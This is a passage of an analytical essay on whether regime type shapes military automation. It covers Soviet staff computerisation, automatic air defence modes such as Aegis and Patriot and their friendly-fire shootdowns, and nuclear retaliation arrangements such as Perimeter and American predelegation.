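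They gave a technical reason for treating weapons and staffs differently. Controlling a weapon depends on numbers such as speed, altitude and coordinates, while a staff's work depends on relations between departments, services and levels of command, which are very hard to reduce to rules. A commander could still use linear programming to divide warheads among targets and probability theory to predict the results of a strike. But they told their students that a commander's decision is always more than the sum of the calculations. Half a century later, Goldfarb and Lindsay made a similar distinction between prediction and judgment.

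Zakharov also defended the commander's role against the staff. Some officers had proposed that the staff plan and organise everything and leave the general to sign the documents. Zakharov called this clearly mistaken, because the commander is "the central figure in troop control". The Soviet insistence on human decision was therefore partly a defence of one-man command, and it left largely open how much choice lower-level commanders should have.

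A commander may also have little left to decide if a machine has already picked the best option and he has only minutes to answer. Kern describes a Soviet habit of looking for the one correct solution to each tactical problem. By the 1970s Soviet writers wanted specialists to work out algorithms in peacetime for the situations a commander might meet. In battle he would identify the situation and the computer would retrieve the stored answer. One of these writers warned that a computer given an unfamiliar problem would return the answer to the nearest familiar one. The commander would have to notice the mismatch himself, even though his training was meant to make his use of the algorithms automatic.

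### Civilian computers or a purpose-built system

Officers who read *Military Thought* openly disagreed about how to automate the army's staffs. Early in 1968 P. Kurochkin, a lieutenant general of communications troops, proposed giving fronts and armies the MINSK-22, a general-purpose civilian computer, and linking it through existing communications. He based the proposal on a trial system called OPYT in the Leningrad Military District, one of the territorial commands that ran the army in peacetime. OPYT solved everyday problems 3.1 times faster than staff working by hand.

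Five colonels replied in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976). Kolgushkin argued that a threefold gain would not help with the most important task, hitting enemy missiles before they fired or moved. For that, staffs needed to pass and process information 20 to 30 times faster. Chernyshev added that American nuclear artillery stayed in position for about five minutes and a Lance missile for 20 to 25, while a Soviet division needed up to two hours to compile a full report after a massed nuclear strike. In his model, automating calculation alone shortened the control cycle by only 16 per cent, because officers still had to collect, code and enter the data by hand.

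A figure in the Academy lecture supports him. According to the CIA translation, computing took only about five per cent of the time spent solving a problem in exercises. The rest went on preparing data, sending it and copying it into record books, so a faster computer could have shortened the wait by at most about five per cent. The wait was usually 60 to 90 minutes, or 25 to 30 with experienced officers and good preparation.

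Communications were also too error-prone. Malenko, the fourth colonel, wrote that existing wire lines garbled about one character in 1,000 and radio at least one in 100, while an automated system could tolerate one in 10,000 at most. Kurochkin's remedy was to read messages back or send them three times, which used up the time the computer was meant to save.

The fifth colonel, Khabarov, who wrote the lecture with Anureyev, defended the civilian machines. He said they were available at once and would accustom officers to working with computers. His example was dividing up personnel for mobilization, which kept 30 officers busy for two to two and a half months and took a computer eight to ten hours. The two sides disagreed less than it sounded, since Khabarov wanted a purpose-built system eventually and most of his opponents accepted the MINSK-22 for peacetime work and training.

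Sagaydak complained that the ground forces had spent money on automation for ten years without coordination. The total, he wrote, would have paid for a substantial part of a complete system, but they had ended up with devices that could not work together. Gerovitch describes the same failure in the civilian economy, where each ministry built its own information system and guarded its data, even though the Soviet state was centralised.

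### Initiative inside the plan

Zakharov thought nuclear war would require even more centralization than the war against Germany. In that war, the supreme headquarters had usually asked front commanders for their opinions before settling a plan, but he expected future commanders to decide alone or after a short talk with a few subordinates. In the same article, however, he wanted subordinates who knew an operation's aim to be ready to make crucial decisions without waiting for instructions, which sounds close to mission command.

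Kern finds that Soviet military writing used "initiative" narrowly, to mean finding the best way to carry out a superior's plan without ever changing it. He retells a story from the army newspaper *Red Star* about a lieutenant leading a column along a prescribed road. His commander had told him to use his judgment if rain made the road impassable. The lieutenant could see where other vehicles had driven round a boggy stretch, but he kept to the road and his column got stuck. The newspaper blamed him for lacking initiative. It also criticised a second lieutenant for testing a new training method on his own after his commander had told him to work on it further.

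Kern attributes such caution to incentives. After every exercise, critics openly discussed mistakes and named the officers responsible, judging their decisions politically as well as militarily. An officer who failed had an excuse only if he had followed orders. Articles calling for initiative could hardly make officers less cautious while the penalties stayed the same.

### What the forces received

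By 1968, automation had advanced furthest in weapons. The lecture reports that whole air defence units already had automated control systems, and that similar systems were widely used in the air forces and navy. For army staffs, the minister of defence chose the civilian approach. In September 1967 he ordered that the headquarters of all military districts have computer centres by 1970, equipped with punch-card machines and MINSK-22 computers.

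Zakharov reviewed progress in a 1970 article, issued by the CIA in 1975 as *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment and Ways to Increase the Effectiveness*. He described three stages of automation: separate computers for separate calculations, then automated sectors that shared data, and finally an integrated system across many levels of command. The General Staff was still completing the first stage. The rocket forces were ahead, using computers alongside an automatic control system called SIGNAL. He admitted that elsewhere the quality of computer work still fell short of what commands needed.

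The purpose-built field system took much longer. Military Review's *Maneuver*, published on a Russian military website, dates the order for an automated system for a front's troops to May 1964 and the draft design to 1965. Five years later, Zakharov was still describing integrated automation as something to come. Anyone judging the Soviet army by its doctrine in those years would have greatly overestimated how much of its command was automated.

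### To save time or to tighten control?

Kern concludes that automation was a perfect answer to the Soviet leadership's lack of trust, because machines "have no ulterior or seditious motives". He also thinks the Main Political Administration, the party's organisation inside the armed forces, grew keener on computing as its usefulness for control became clearer. Kern, an American officer, inferred this mainly from openly published Soviet writing. In the secret articles, the case for automation rests almost entirely on time, workload and the size of staffs, but for the reason already given, the lack of any mention of distrust proves little.

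The work the army gave its first computers suggests that its leaders were not mainly worried about controlling their officers. *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information* (Abramov and Savelyev, 1978) describes plans for the Leningrad system in 1964. The system's everyday tasks included tracking aviation fuel, compiling information on food supplies and working out how many warheads the artillery and rocket troops needed for a year's training. Leaders who mainly feared their officers would probably have used a scarce computer for something else. But the party already had political officers and separate reporting channels to watch commanders, so it had less need of computers for that.

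The Soviets thus seem to have automated mainly to save time, but centralism influenced how they did it. The planners wanted a network with the General Staff's system at the top and each front's system connected to it. Zakharov expected subordinates to act alone in emergencies, yet he called new control equipment, communications and automation the main task. Even so, Kern noticed that Soviet commanders were more willing to decentralize in air defence, where automation was most advanced. He suggested that this willingness might spread as other forces acquired tested systems. A unit with such a system would act alone but by headquarters' rules, like the submarine drone under advance directives.

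## Air and missile defence: automatic fire under every kind of government

The United States first tried to automate command on a large scale in air defence, which was also where Soviet automation had gone furthest by the late 1960s. The attacker determines how long the defender has to respond, and a government that decides too slowly gets hit, whatever its politics. The theory predicts that regime type matters little where people can't decide fast enough, so democracies and autocracies should have built much the same machines.

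### SAGE and its Soviet counterpart

The United States designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) in the 1950s to stop Soviet bombers. Imbrie and Buchanan, in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, put its cost at almost $100 billion in 2022 dollars, more than double that of the Manhattan Project. Each of its twenty sites held two 250-ton computers.

Radar stations sent their readings to a site over telephone lines. The computer combined them into tracks, each with a position, course and speed, and displayed them on screens. Operators compared the tracks with filed flight plans to decide which aircraft were friendly, and an officer chose which interceptor or missile to send against an aircraft that was not. The computer then calculated a course to the target and could radio it directly to the autopilot of a suitably equipped fighter. The pilot handled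 the takeoff, the final attack and the landing.

In the Battle of Britain, people plotted radar reports and directed fighters by hand. SAGE automated most of the plotting and arithmetic, but people still identified the aircraft and ordered the attack. The Soviet Union divided the work in much the same way. Its Vozdukh-1 system, in use in the 1960s, calculated interceptions on the ground and sent steering commands to the fighter.

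Both networks gave pilots less freedom than their predecessors had in the Second World War, although one served a democracy and the other a one-party state. It is harder to compare who could order an attack. Some Soviet writers wanted more independence for the lower levels of air defence, which suggests that those levels did not yet have enough.

### Six seconds to fire

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. Navies realised that their defences reacted too slowly, and several countries developed short-range guns and missiles that could find and fire at a target automatically. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and found that the first of these entered service at almost the same time: the French Crotale in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in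 1980.

Later models react at similar speeds. Bode and Watts report about six seconds between detection and firing for the Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the British Rapier FSC and two Russian systems, the Kashtan-M and Pantsir-S1. They need to be this fast because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in under 17. At the higher speed, an operator who needs ten seconds to read the screen and consult a superior uses up most of the available time. Under the time inequality from the 1968 Soviet lecture, the defender has to shorten his own decision because he cannot slow the missile.

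Most air and missile defence systems have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that fits its programmed criteria, and the operator can only veto a launch. The developers of India's ballistic missile defence described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception.

### Aegis: the captain's rules

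Aegis, the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships, lets a captain make many firing decisions in advance. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the procedure in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The captain approves "doctrine statements", which use features such as speed, altitude and direction to specify which tracks (detected objects) the system may engage. In the most automated setting, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits an active statement. The crew can stop the firing with a switch that blocks all launches.

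In the worst Aegis disaster, a person made the decision to fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to identify them. Its displays showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending. Bode and Watts trace the mistake partly to a changed track number. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number, and the old one now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers didn't know about the change. He fired four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

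The frigate USS *Sides*, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Rogers was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats and was operating under looser rules of engagement, which Washington had introduced after an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in 1987. Captains were now to act aggressively if they believed they were under threat. Within about a year of the *Stark* attack, an elected government had given its captains more authority without changing Aegis.

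### Patriot: an automatic mode borrowed from nuclear war

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with the US Army's Patriot missile system as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone halts it, though the crew can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person can influence what the software does.

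Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a government facing nuclear attack will tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

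The Army changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step. It was delighted with the results, although a congressional report later found that Patriot had destroyed fewer than 9 per cent of the Scuds launched. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about heavy reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

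### The shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The lieutenant who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training.

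Commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But a ready launcher in automatic mode needed no further order to fire, and one fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

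A human decided to fire only in the first case, but both crews were acting on a false classification. Patriot fired at only 11 targets in that war, two of which were friendly aircraft. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked the Patriot battery after being warned that a radar had locked on to him.

The official inquiries quoted by Bode and Watts put much of the blame on how the Army had taught crews to view the system. The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also criticised the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles for covering the many types in use worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board said that crews had learned to trust the software under a largely automatic procedure, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks. It was puzzled that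 nobody had fixed the poor identification of friendly aircraft, which had shown up in many training exercises.

Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias, but the crews had little other information to rely on. The Army had not told them how unreliable the classifications could be, and Hawley argues that people are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem further back, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

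In response to the deaths, the Army changed Patriot's chain of command to add oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. This fits Farrell, Newman and Wallace's view that democracies can correct such errors. But the changes came more than a decade after Hawley's warning, and in 2017 he still considered the training too short.

### Forty militaries

Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "basically 40 militaries" have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His main example was Phalanx, a close-in naval system whose operator can switch on the algorithm when too many missiles are approaching. He named no countries, but the figure is plausible. Bode and Watts cite estimates that more than 45 states operate close-in naval systems and that 89 have air defence systems of some kind.

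They also list the users of particular systems. The table sorts some of these users by regime type, but only roughly, because a few, such as Ukraine and Georgia, fall between the categories.

| System | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (American) | United States, Germany, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Buk (Soviet and Russian) | India, Ukraine, Georgia | Russia, Algeria, Azerbaijan, Egypt, Iran, Syria, Venezuela |

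China, a one-party state, builds and exports its own systems. The users therefore include monarchies, a clerical regime, personal dictatorships and a communist state, as well as some of the world's most secure democracies. They also differ in command style, as Israel and Egypt do, though both have Patriot.

These lists record purchases, however, and air defence purchases depend heavily on alliances. Saudi Arabia has Patriot's automatic mode because the United States sold it Patriot, regardless of what the Saudi royal family thinks of its officers. Countries that developed their own such systems are better evidence. Britain, France, the Netherlands, the United States and the Soviet Union all did so, which is hard to explain except by the speed of the threat.

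### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing defend

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares how the United States, Russia and China develop these weapons and what they say about them at the United Nations. The American delegation has presented Aegis and Phalanx as models of how people and machines should work together. Like the Pentagon's directive, it asks for "appropriate" human judgment, with the level depending on the circumstances. Russia says that the debate should exclude highly automated weapons already in service, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

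China supports a ban on autonomous weapons. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, reports that its delegates insist such weapons must always stay under human control. But Bode and colleagues point out that China defined these weapons narrowly in 2018. To qualify, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a Patriot in automatic mode, because its crew can switch it off.

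All three governments have taken positions that would not restrict their automatic air defences. Creutz (2026) finds in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the great powers are still reluctant to accept regulation. Bode and colleagues worry that years of using such weapons have set a low standard for human control without public debate. They may be right, but their comparison covers diplomacy and weapons development, so it does not establish how often Chinese or Russian crews use the automatic mode or whose permission they need.

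### When the automatic mode is on

Rules of engagement settle those questions, and armed forces keep them secret and change them often. Bode and Watts warn that a system with an automatic mode may seldom be used in that mode. They also found public information on Chinese systems especially vague. Shootdowns of airliners give outsiders a rare view of the rules in practice, but governments differ in how much they admit. The Pentagon published an investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown. Iran at first said it was scientifically impossible that a missile had hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, then admitted responsibility three days after the crash. When Bode and Watts were writing, Russia still denied any part in the 2014 destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, although investigators had traced the Buk launcher to Russia.

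The Iranian case is the most informative about an autocracy. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops. Its air defences were on their highest alert and had been warned that cruise missiles were on the way. The crew of a Russian-made Tor-M1 mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian commander, the operator tried to get approval from his superiors but could not reach them. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the software's criteria.

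The United States also tried to have someone above the crew decide when to fire. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested. Both governments wanted a superior to approve each launch of a weapon built for situations that leave no time to ask.

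Patriot thus went from automatic fire to almost no authority to fire on its own within a few weeks, under the same president and with the same equipment. Practice also varies between services. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how differently two organisations can use similar technology. Because practice varies so much within one democracy, a handful of accidents is too little evidence to show whether autocracies are generally quicker to turn on the automatic mode.

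Air defence may also be unusually easy to automate for a ruler who fears a coup. A missile battery could shoot down his plane, but it can't be used to arrest him or occupy the television station. He can therefore let it fire automatically without deciding how far he trusts his army. That would be harder with armed robots in the capital.

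## Nuclear retaliation when leaders are cut off: the Soviet machine and delegated commanders

An air defence crew that loses contact with headquarters can still see what is coming and shoot at it, but a nuclear missile crew can do very little without an order, and usually a code, from above. An enemy who strikes first will try to kill the people who can send them, which strategists call decapitation. Both superpowers feared such an attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a network of sensors, bunkers and rockets that could transmit a launch order after the leadership in Moscow was dead. The United States relied on predelegation, in which presidents authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. The one-party state thus seems to have relied more on a device, and the democracy more on its commanders. A theory of rulers who fear their officers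 would predict this difference, but there are several other possible explanations.

### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Political scientists call the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma, and Feaver explored it in the early 1990s, before he developed his agency theory. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, gives the example of a state that stores its weapons in pieces. This makes an unauthorised launch much harder, but the state needs longer to get ready and could lose its arsenal in a surprise attack. Keeping complete weapons ready to fire reduces these risks but makes an unauthorised launch easier. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add that elected civilians want tighter control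 over nuclear weapons than over any others.

Feaver called the two basic solutions assertive and delegative control. Assertive control often relies on permissive action links, electronic locks that disable a warhead until someone enters a code. If the leaders die, an arsenal under assertive control may be useless, but under delegative control officers already hold the weapons and can still retaliate. With Perimeter, the Soviets tried to keep assertive control in peacetime and still guarantee retaliation if the leaders died.

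### How Perimeter worked

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces Soviet nuclear command to a strategy that a government commission recommended in the late 1960s. The Soviet Union would absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, instead of launching as soon as it received a warning. The strategy required missiles in hardened silos and a command network that would work under attack. The designers also wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

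In normal times the network could not physically carry a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably have spoken over a secure line. If they agreed, they would have sent a "preliminary command", which connected the network but did not order a launch. They would then usually have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

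Perimeter covered the possibility that those explosions would kill them. Another account of it comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. Together, the two accounts suggest the following steps:

1. The leadership authorised a reserve command post to act under set conditions, probably as part of the preliminary command. The General Staff sent the post a piece of the unlock codes that it normally withheld from lower ranks.
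2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Other equipment checked whether the post had lost contact with the General Staff and the country's leaders.
4. If both checks were positive, a small crew in the bunker could send a launch order through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
5. These command rockets took off and flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order and the codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews.

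Requiring two signs of an attack made a false alarm less likely but a failure to retaliate more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each check detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the two checks together give a false alarm only 0.01 per cent of the time, but they miss about 10 per cent of real attacks. But the errors might not be independent, because a single missile that hit Moscow by accident could trigger the sensors and cut off the leadership at the same moment. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. If the explosion had killed those leaders, only the crew in the bunker could have decided to hold back.

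On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested its system for launching missiles by radio signal from a command rocket. According to Blair, the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, serving as the command rocket. The SS-20 flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, which flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test. The exercise proved that a signal from a rocket could launch a distant missile. It is weaker evidence about who or what would have started the process in a war, because the General Staff was alive and activated the system itself.

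### How automatic was it?

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically. But he also wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and he did not say whether the team could refuse.

The original plan for Perimeter was more automatic than the system that entered service, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. The leadership could have switched the system on at the first sign of an attack, and the command rockets would then have launched by themselves unless someone sent an order to stop within a certain time. The planners later rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop it after a false alarm. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the automatic version was never deployed and that a person has to order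 the launch of the command rockets.

Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation ever entered service. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed them around the end of the Cold War, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises their accounts. Colonel General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Several others said that it did enter service, but that the leadership would have activated it only in a crisis.

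Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the rocket forces who had worked on nuclear command systems, is an important witness for the less automatic version. He was one of the main sources for *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the American journalist David Hoffman. Hoffman describes a fully automatic design that the Soviets considered and rejected, and a final one in which duty officers deep underground took the last step. Podvig also relies on Yarynich for the conditions under which the reserve post could act, so his account and Hoffman's are not fully independent. But Podvig also cites Soviet documents that describe a 1980s proposal to activate an automatic mode during a period of threat and warn the enemy that it was on. The proposal lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated in that mode.

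The documents deserve more weight than the memories, and the witnesses may disagree less than they seem. An officer could reasonably call Perimeter automatic because sensors checked the conditions and rockets bypassed the missile crews, even if someone in a bunker had to act in between. The evidence therefore favours the view that Perimeter included a human step. We don't know how much freedom that person had. If his orders were to launch whenever both checks were positive, he was part of the process but had little to decide.

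Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter as a system that would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. On this description, the machine's purpose was to transfer authority, and the official would still decide whether to fire. Yarynich argued that the system could even make war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true.

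### American commanders with authority in advance

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for him or his successor to decide. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defence secretary to make sure every commander concerned understood them the same way. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s.

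Predelegation cost almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack. It was also faster than the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through Congress to the cabinet. A nuclear strike might kill most of those people, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Predelegation kept retaliation legal because the written instructions took the place of the president's order, and he could take command again once communications returned.

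The disadvantage, Feaver and Geers explain, is that a commander who may have to act without the president must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, so he can make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, gave cause for worry in 1957 when he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have meant a pre-emptive nuclear strike on his own judgment.

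Written instructions could also be as crude as a computer program. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so a general who followed it exactly might have devastated China in response to a Soviet attack. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders aim the response at one country or the other, and keeping the reply to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

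The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorisations in 1976. American planners still considered predelegation in the 1980s, and the public does not know whether any of it remains.

### A device or a general?

Blair wrote that the American system had "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority" than the Soviet one. American commanders could act in much the same circumstances as Perimeter, when they had lost contact with national leaders and nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil.

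Soviet practice in Europe supports the view that Soviet leaders were less willing to trust field commanders. A BDM interviewee said that if NATO troops were about to overrun a Soviet nuclear site, standard procedure was to destroy the weapons, not fire them. By contrast, during the Cuban missile crisis, NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

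But the Soviet leadership trusted some generals a great deal. The chief of the General Staff took part in the decision to retaliate, and his staff held the codes. The controls also restrained the politicians. According to the 2001 chapter, the system would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to create that signal by hand. An American president, by contrast, can order a nuclear strike alone. Because the Soviet controls bound the leader as well as his officers, they look more like the work of a collective party leadership than of a dictator who fears a coup.

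Geography also gave Moscow a stronger reason to prepare for retaliation after an attack. The United States had forward radars and satellites that gave its president at least several minutes to decide. The Soviet Union had no forward radars, and Podvig argues that the satellites it eventually launched did not significantly lengthen the time for a decision. The 2001 chapter suggests this was because radar normally had to confirm a satellite's warning before the attack signal went out. With so little time to decide, Moscow needed a way to retaliate after losing its leaders, but a marshal in a distant bunker could also have given the order.

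Differences in weapons help explain why the Soviet solution was more mechanical. A radio signal can fire a missile from a silo, but a submarine or a bomber needs its crew. The Soviet Union depended heavily on land-based missiles, partly because its geography made submarines hard to deploy. The United States put much more of its force at sea, where crews could physically fire even if they lost contact with Washington.

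The two arrangements also date from different periods. Eisenhower approved predelegation in 1957, before anyone could have built Perimeter, and his successors were reportedly planning to withdraw that authority at about the time Soviet engineers were designing the system. The United States had command rockets too, from the 1960s. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System could broadcast launch orders from high above the earth, but crews still had to carry them out.

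Finally, Perimeter probably left the last decision to an officer far junior to the American commanders. If he had real discretion, the Soviet system was a form of predelegation. The main difference was that the American commanders always had their authority, while the Soviet crew received it only when the leadership activated the system. Either distrust of officers or fear of accidents would explain that difference, so the contrast between the superpowers is weak evidence that autocrats prefer machines.

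### When states delegate

Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and seven others now have nuclear weapons. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that the choice between assertive and delegative control is too static to describe them. Someone in uniform has to fire the weapon, so every state that means to use its arsenal must at some point hand the military the physical ability to do so, and for Narang "the question is when." This ability is separate from authority, since a British submarine crew has everything it needs to launch its missiles whether or not it has permission.

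Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, sorts states by the same test. He calls a state delegative if it hands over the ability to fire while still at peace, conditional if it does so early in a crisis, and assertive if it waits until late in one. He predicts a state's choice from three variables: whether it has a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, whether its regime faces serious threats at home, and how much autonomy its military has.

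| Stronger enemy nearby? | Serious threat to the regime at home? | Predicted control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| No | Yes | Assertive |
| No | No | Delegative if the military has high autonomy, assertive if it has little |

A weaker state wants its enemy to believe that even a limited invasion could lead to nuclear war, and officers who can fire quickly make that easier to believe. A ruler in danger at home wants to keep nuclear weapons away from his rivals. If neither the enemy nor rivals at home are a pressing danger, an influential military gets what it wants, which Arceneaux thinks is fewer locks on the weapons and more freedom to plan.

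He finds that India has kept assertive control throughout its nuclear history. He judges that the conventional balance protects it well enough against both Pakistan and China, and that no domestic group seriously threatens its political system. The decision therefore depends on the military's autonomy, which is low in nuclear matters because Indian politicians have deliberately kept officers out of them. Narang is less certain and thinks India might release its weapons early in a crisis.

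Pakistan faces a stronger India across a border that an army can cross, and it has a history of military coups. By Arceneaux's reasoning, it should keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it early in a crisis, which is what Narang describes. In peacetime, Pakistan stores its weapons unassembled or apart from their launchers. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably fit warheads to its short-range Nasr missiles and prepare to move them towards the front. The crews would still need an order to fire, but there might be few if any physical locks to stop them from firing without one. Narang cites a retired Pakistani brigadier, Feroz Khan, who has suggested that this part of the force must be able to fire even if its communications fail.

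These cases fit poorly with Feaver's prediction, drawn from principal-agent theory, that governments with obedient armies will delegate more and governments that fear coups will delegate less. India keeps its officers away from the weapons even though it has had no coup, while Pakistan, which has had several, would probably let its officers have usable weapons early in a war. The theory does fit Pakistan's tight control in peacetime, but in a crisis the danger from India seems to outweigh the fear of a coup. Pakistan's army also dominates nuclear policy, so civilians are hardly the ones deciding how far to trust soldiers.

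The next table compares all nine nuclear states. The entries for Russia, North Korea and China draw partly on Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*.

| State | Regime | When officers gain the ability to fire |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain | Democracy | Peacetime, at least on submarines |
| France | Democracy | Probably peacetime |
| Israel | Democracy | In the middle of a war, under its Cold War strategy |
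| India | Democracy | Late (Arceneaux) or possibly early (Narang) |
| Pakistan | Alternating civilian and military rule | Early in a crisis |
| Russia | Personal autocracy | Early in a crisis |
| North Korea | Family dictatorship | Probably early in a crisis |
| China | One-party state | Late, perhaps after absorbing a nuclear attack |

The states that delegate in peacetime are all democracies, as Feaver might expect, but they are also rich countries with reliable controls and submarines at sea. Among the autocracies, China waits much longer to delegate than Russia or North Korea. The Russian entry is also open to dispute. Arceneaux writes that Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime, while Podvig describes Soviet crews in charge of armed silo missiles from the 1960s onwards, though the command network blocked any launch.

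### From officers to machines

These studies also help explain why states rely on machines, because some of the same pressures apply. A state that fears losing its leaders, or has only minutes to respond, must arrange in advance for someone or something else to act. As these pressures grow, delegating to officers and using automatic systems both become more attractive.

But a state that distrusts its officers may not trust a machine either. It can instead keep the decision at the top and accept the risk that it will be unable to retaliate. India and China appear to have done this, and neither has a known equivalent of Perimeter. If distrust of officers led directly to automation, these two states would be among the most likely to have such a system.

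The research on timing also measures only the ability to fire. An officer with that ability may lack permission or refuse to act, but a machine with fixed rules fires as soon as its conditions are met. Giving a submarine crew the ability to launch is therefore a much smaller step than giving it to software. However, using software would avoid the danger of a commander who wants to strike first, as LeMay did.

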